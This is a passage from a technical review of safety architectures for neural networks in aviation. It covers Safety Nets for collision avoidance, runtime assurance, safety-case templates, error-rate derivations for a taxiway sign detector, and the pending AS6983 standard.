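Because the conventional backup must be correct everywhere, it could do the whole job, so Fenn et al. ask why anyone would need the network. For ACAS Xu, they answer that networks save memory and power, so the benefit is mostly efficiency rather than safety.

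In this design, having a backup does not lower the assurance level required of the network. Runtime assurance may allow a DAL C network with a DAL A wrapper, but here the network's answer goes straight to the output for most inputs, and nothing checks it at that moment. Fenn and colleagues therefore treat the arrangement as a single channel, in which every part inherits the full assurance requirement. Their symposium slides describe this as "No relief in assurance of primary despite safe backup". The channels also provide no redundancy, because losing one removes the function for its share of the inputs. For critical functions, Fenn and colleagues expect designers to combine input partitioning with runtime assurance, a backup, or three redundant channels that vote.

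### Safety Nets in 2026

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have since developed the hybrid design further. Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, described a Safety Net as a sparse table that stores only the points where the networks are known to fail. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built and released two complete examples using HCAS and VCAS, simplified horizontal and vertical systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had published because parts of ACAS X were not publicly available.

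Christensen and colleagues trained the networks on every grid point and tested them on the same points, because the aim was to memorise a finite table. Testing on the training data would be a mistake in most machine learning, since it cannot show how a network handles new data. Wherever a network gave the wrong advisory, they stored the right one.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
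| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from a 4 GiB table | About 860 times | About 18 times |

Both systems would fit in current avionics memory, and both responded in under 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation processor. But the reductions are less impressive than they look, because the 4 GiB baseline is a table for ACAS X, which covers many more encounters than HCAS or VCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer put the VCAS table at 1.22 gigabytes, so the vertical saving is about fivefold.

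Even that comparison favors the Safety Nets, because they return only the best advisory, while the original table holds a score for every advisory, which ACAS X uses when several aircraft are nearby. A plain table of the best advisories, with one byte for each grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues do not make this comparison. They estimate that more efficient storage would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the plain table could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories. Networks may save more on the much larger tables of the full ACAS X, but these two examples do not show it. Christensen and colleagues warn that a full-scale Safety Net would be considerably larger than theirs.

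The guarantee of correctness also applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point, while the original table interpolates between points, so the two can give different advisories. If the 41 bearings in HCAS are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift an intruder 10,000 feet away by nearly 800 feet to one side. By comparison, a near mid-air collision means a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the continuous regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and no vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

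Rounding also has the advantage of leaving a finite number of cases to check. Bak and Tran rounded the inputs to the 45 networks, which let them prove that the rounded system avoided every collision when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Their proof covered whole encounters over time, whereas agreement with a table at each grid point makes a system only as safe as the table and the rounding together.

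Fenn and colleagues' claim that the backup could do the whole job is wrong as a description of the equipment on board, both for the DLR systems and for Damour and colleagues' original design. A table that contains only corrections has no output for the other 98% or more of grid points, so the stored corrections could not replace the VCAS networks if they stopped working in flight.

The claim does hold for the development process. Engineers can find the network's errors only by comparing it with a complete table they already trust. So a conventional solution to the whole problem must exist on the ground, even if it is too large to carry on the aircraft, and the network's contribution is still to compress that solution.

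The network still has to meet the full assurance requirement, but exhaustive testing makes the evidence much easier to produce. Christensen and colleagues argue that their check satisfies several of EASA's learning assurance objectives by construction, including one that requires a bound on how much worse a network performs outside its training data. That difference is zero on the grid. Engineers would still have to repeat the check on the aircraft's own processor, where small differences in arithmetic could change an advisory when two scores are nearly equal.

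This evidence is available only because the inputs are few and a trusted answer exists for each. A system that detects runways in camera images has neither advantage. Even with only 100 pixels, each either black or white, there are more than 10³⁰ possible images, and no table gives the right answer for them.

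## Safety arguments, later work and citations

An architecture makes a system safe only if each part does what the design assumes. A safety argument states those assumptions as claims and gives evidence for each one, so the choice of architecture also determines which claims engineers will have to prove. Fenn and colleagues describe architects as working by trial, proposing a structure and then using analysis or argument to find out whether it is safe.

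A safety argument for a neural network at DAL C inside a runtime assurance wrapper at DAL A would need at least four claims. Three are the conditions that Fenn and colleagues draw from current processes, and the fourth follows from their remarks on switching.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network meets DAL C | Records of its requirements, data, training and tests | Research demonstrations for a few applications |
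| The monitor detects every failure of the network in all conditions | A proof, or tests on failures like those met in flight | Weak for cameras: the three monitors of Dario and colleagues missed about half the errors |
| No failure of the network can disable the monitor | Analysis of shared processors, power and data | Achievable in principle |
| The backup can take over safely wherever the switch may act | Conventional verification, plus tests of the handover | Good for the backup, less so for the switching points |

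The entry for DAL C has improved since 2023. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine-learned systems can fit conventional assurance processes up to DAL C in selected applications, including a classifier for runway signs, but that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level.

The argument fails if any of the four claims fails, but another architecture would need different claims. Input partitioning, for example, replaces the claim about the monitor with a claim that the network is right wherever the system uses it. Comparing patterns helps a designer find the set of claims that is easiest to prove for the task.

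Fenn and colleagues list what engineers must show for each design but supply no argument templates. They end by recommending that future work produce a catalogue of architectural patterns, a framework for assessing whether a pattern suits a given system, and assurance-case patterns to accompany the catalogue.

### Argument templates and the ACAS Xu case

Some of the templates already existed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) presents a set written for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. One template covers an autonomous system with a safety monitor and at least one machine-learned part, an arrangement close to runtime assurance. Others cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a learned component such as a sensor, changes to the system over time, and "argument defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim or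 its evidence. Fenn and colleagues do not cite this work.

Fenn and colleagues also do not cite the closest match in aviation, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022), published seven months earlier. That paper built an argument for the hybrid version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which combines neural networks with a lookup table. All five of its authors had also worked on the hybrid design.

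They wrote the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents safety arguments as diagrams. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines the notation in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021). Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom point to evidence. Other symbols record context and assumptions, so a reviewer can see what each claim depends on.

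Christensen and colleagues summarise the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The lookup table is the formal specification, so the correct advisory for any encounter is the one in the table.
2. For each box of encounters, the engineers either have a proof that the networks agree with the table or use the table's own entries. To find the proofs, they try a fast tool called DeepPoly first, then two solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes it leaves undecided.
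3. The complete system therefore agrees with its specification everywhere, which amounts to exhaustive verification against the requirements.
4. Each piece of evidence, such as a formal proof or a performance measurement, supports a learning assurance objective in the draft aviation standard for AI.

The reasoning is strong because it does not depend on how well the networks handle unfamiliar inputs, but it depends heavily on step 1. Agreement with the table does not prove that the table is right, which Fenn and colleagues require when they ask for a backup that is correct against a validated specification. Outsiders also could not rerun the proofs, because the researchers did not release their implementation.

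Gabreau and colleagues warn that they worked from an unpublished draft of the standard, interpreted it freely, and expected to have to change parts of the argument to fit the final text. Their work shows that it is possible to write an assurance-case pattern for input partitioning when a complete reference solution exists, but it helps little with the monitor's main claim in runtime assurance, where no such reference exists.

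More recent templates are less specific to aviation. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers a reusable library of templates for AI systems in general. They address problems such as judging risk when no correct answer is available for comparison and keeping a safety case current as developers update a system. They are not tied to particular arrangements of monitors and backups, so they do not provide the argument pattern for each catalogue entry that Fenn and colleagues asked for.

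### The catalogue and the assessment framework

Fenn and colleagues' paper is a partial draft of the catalogue. ARP 4754, their source for the active monitor and the backup, lists three more patterns that they did not analyse: partitioned design, and two that use dissimilar designs for the same aircraft function, one with full independence and one without. Earlier assessments of safety patterns did not consider machine learning, and more recent ones that did were about road vehicles.

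In their symposium slides, they also proposed checking patterns against the standard computing platforms that aircraft already use. One of these, integrated modular avionics, puts several functions on shared computers. A monitor and a network that look independent in a diagram may depend on the same processor, so the safety argument needs extra evidence that a fault in one cannot spread to the other.

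Later researchers have added individual designs, such as the Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues and the cooperative safety layer of Bansal and colleagues, but not a general catalogue. Dario and colleagues come closer to one, though only for monitors. They observe that methods for monitoring learned systems come from separate research communities, and they sort these methods by the kind of input risk each addresses. A designer can use this scheme to see which risks a proposed set of monitors leaves uncovered, but not to choose between a monitor and an alternative such as input partitioning.

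The assessment framework would serve that purpose. Fenn and colleagues mention two existing general methods for comparing architectures, the Architecture Trade-off Analysis Method and NASA's trade trees. In both, engineers set out the options, weight attributes such as reliability, safety and security, and score every option under several scenarios. Scoring is difficult with a neural network because an architecture may look excellent on paper and still depend on a claim that nobody can support. The framework would therefore have to judge how hard the evidence is to produce as well as how well the design would work.

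A NASA report by Brat and Pai provides some of the material on runtime assurance. It groups its recommendations under the development process, monitors, backups, the runtime assurance capability as a whole, architecture and integration, and other matters. A designer who has already chosen runtime assurance could use the recommendations as a checklist, but they do not rank it against other patterns.

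### From a safety target to an error rate per image

A framework of this kind would also need the failure rates that were missing in 2023. Pai's later work, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, addresses the related question of how accurate the network must be to meet a given safety requirement for the whole system. It uses an aircraft emergency braking system as the example.

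The system uses a forward-facing camera to film the taxiway and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs. If it confirms a sign, it warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out. The system has a single channel, which he calls the weakest arrangement for both reliability and safety.

Pai first explains how a network can have a failure probability. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so it does not fail at random as a worn component does. The randomness comes from which images it receives. He defines the failure probability as the share of images that the network gets wrong, weighting each image by how often it occurs. For a network that gives yes-or-no answers, he proves that this equals the generalisation error, the average error on new data. Engineers can therefore estimate it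 from test images, provided the images represent what the camera will capture.

The derivation then works downwards from the aircraft to the image:

1. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is an extra layer of protection. A missing or false alert is therefore a failure of only minor severity, with an allowed probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, a diagram that combines the possible causes of a failure, divides this allowance among the parts. Missed signs receive 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves the figure because an average flight passes two signs, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. He states this limit per taxi operation, although the halving makes it in effect a limit per sign.
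3. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
4. The probability of missing a sign must stay below the limit from step 2.

The figure of 12 images depends on the aircraft's stopping distance. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. If the system first has to detect the sign from 85 metres away, it has about 1.2 seconds before the aircraft is too close to stop in time, so it must process roughly ten images a second.

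If p is the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and each image is an independent trial, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network gets wrong. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai requires p to be 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. In an earlier study of the same braking system, Dmitriev and colleagues allowed p to be 0.19 and required only five detections. By Pai's formula, the system would then miss about four signs in 10,000, twice his limit.

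A network that misses the sign in one image in ten therefore seems good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. The formula gives this result because it treats the 12 images as independent chances to see the sign, but they are consecutive frames of one scene. If low sun hides the sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent. He defends the independence assumption by arguing that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, and that the assumption is used only to set those requirements. Engineers must then verify the finished system on realistic, correlated sequences of images, and may not use the formula as evidence that it passes.

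This defence works for the system as a whole, because one of Pai's requirements repeats the target for missed signs, but it does not justify the figure of 0.1 per image. The table below, which is an illustration and not part of his paper, compares his assumption with the opposite extreme, in which the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none.

| Images missed | Signs missed if images are independent | Signs missed if errors come all together |
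|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2% | About 1 in a billion | 1 in 50 |

At 10%, the network could meet the requirement for each image and still miss 500 times as many signs as the target allows. Real errors will fall between the two columns, but the average error rate is not enough to work out where. The last row shows why the method should not be carried over to more dangerous functions, since a network that is wrong on one image in 50 would appear to give a system with a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

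Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the test on whole sequences. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, engineers would need about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without a miss. That is demanding but possible, largely because the failure is minor. Pai also calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images to estimate the network's error rate to within 0.012, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a larger discrepancy. Twelve frames from one approach would not count as twelve independent images.

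The derivation leaves out false alarms, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. For example, if the system needed only five detections to confirm a sign, the same formula would allow the network to miss about 17% of images, but the system would be more likely to confirm a sign that was not there. If it needed seven, the limit on missed images would fall to about 8%.

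The example is also relevant to whether neural networks need additional guidewords for hazard analysis, a question left open in 2023. Pai corrects the earlier braking study for treating a missing alert as loss of function. He classes it as a malfunction, because the equipment can be working normally when the network overlooks a sign. Under SHARD, the same event would be an omission, a guideword that usually indicates loss of function in conventional systems. The difference affects the choice of architecture. Fenn and colleagues expect loss of function to be easier to detect than malfunction, but when a working network overlooks a sign, there is no visible indication of failure and nothing triggers a backup to take over.

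### The unfinished standard

The SAE and EUROCAE committee that prompted the paper had not published its standard by late 2026. The standard was called AS6983 in the United States when Fenn and colleagues wrote, and it also appears as ARP6983 and, in Europe, as ED-324. Pai's 2025 paper describes it as unpublished, and Christensen and colleagues call it "forthcoming" in August 2026. *GURU* (2026), a November paper on automating engineering work with AI agents, still lists it as in development.

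Regulators have also issued guidance. EASA's first concept paper, published in 2021, covered AI that assists a human. The agency extended it in March 2024 to systems in which people and AI work as a team, and published another concept paper on safety-related AI in June 2026. The FAA released a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024.

These documents give more guidance on building a network than on what to put around it. Christensen and colleagues describe EASA's approach as having developers follow a "W-shaped" process, which adds phases for training and checking the model to the usual sequence of design and verification. Developers must show that the model represents its task, that they can bound its errors on new data, and that it behaves stably throughout its operational domain. The right architecture can help an applicant comply, as with Safety Nets, but the applicant still has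 to work out which one to use.

The draft standard had the same gap in 2022, when Fenn and colleagues described its guidance on architecture as "largely implicit". The Safety-Critical Systems Club had by then published objectives for the architecture of autonomous systems, but it deliberately gave no process for meeting them. ASTM's recommended practice covers only runtime assurance. The paper is still worth reading for a newcomer who wants to compare several architectural patterns under civil aviation's rules.

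Pai notes that EASA's 2024 paper proposes relating safety targets to model accuracy but does not explain how to derive one from the other. He expects regulators to make such a derivation compulsory, and he attempts one in his braking example.

### Citations of the paper

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, cite the paper in passing, in two sentences of a survey of standards. They say that it discusses how to apply common aviation patterns to systems with AI, and that it outlines work at KBR/NASA related to the coming standard. This credit omits BAE Systems and the University of York. They do not use the paper's analysis of any pattern, and their own proposal rates a system's trustworthiness by how much independent evidence supports it.

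Pai does not cite the 2023 paper among the 21 references in his 2025 paper, even though he analyses a single channel there and is just as wary of that design.

Several later designs resemble those in the paper but have their own origins. Safety Nets go back to the hybrid ACAS Xu system of 2021, and Bansal and colleagues continue research that Bansal had begun by 2022. Fenn and colleagues cited and drew on both pieces of earlier work, so the resemblance is not evidence that their paper influenced the later designs.

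The standards committee is a more plausible route for influence. Pai helped present the committee's joint project with the FAA at a meeting in November 2024, and he reports that elements of his 2025 work have informed the committee's drafts. Until the standard is public, it will be hard to judge whether the 2023 analysis of patterns has also informed them.
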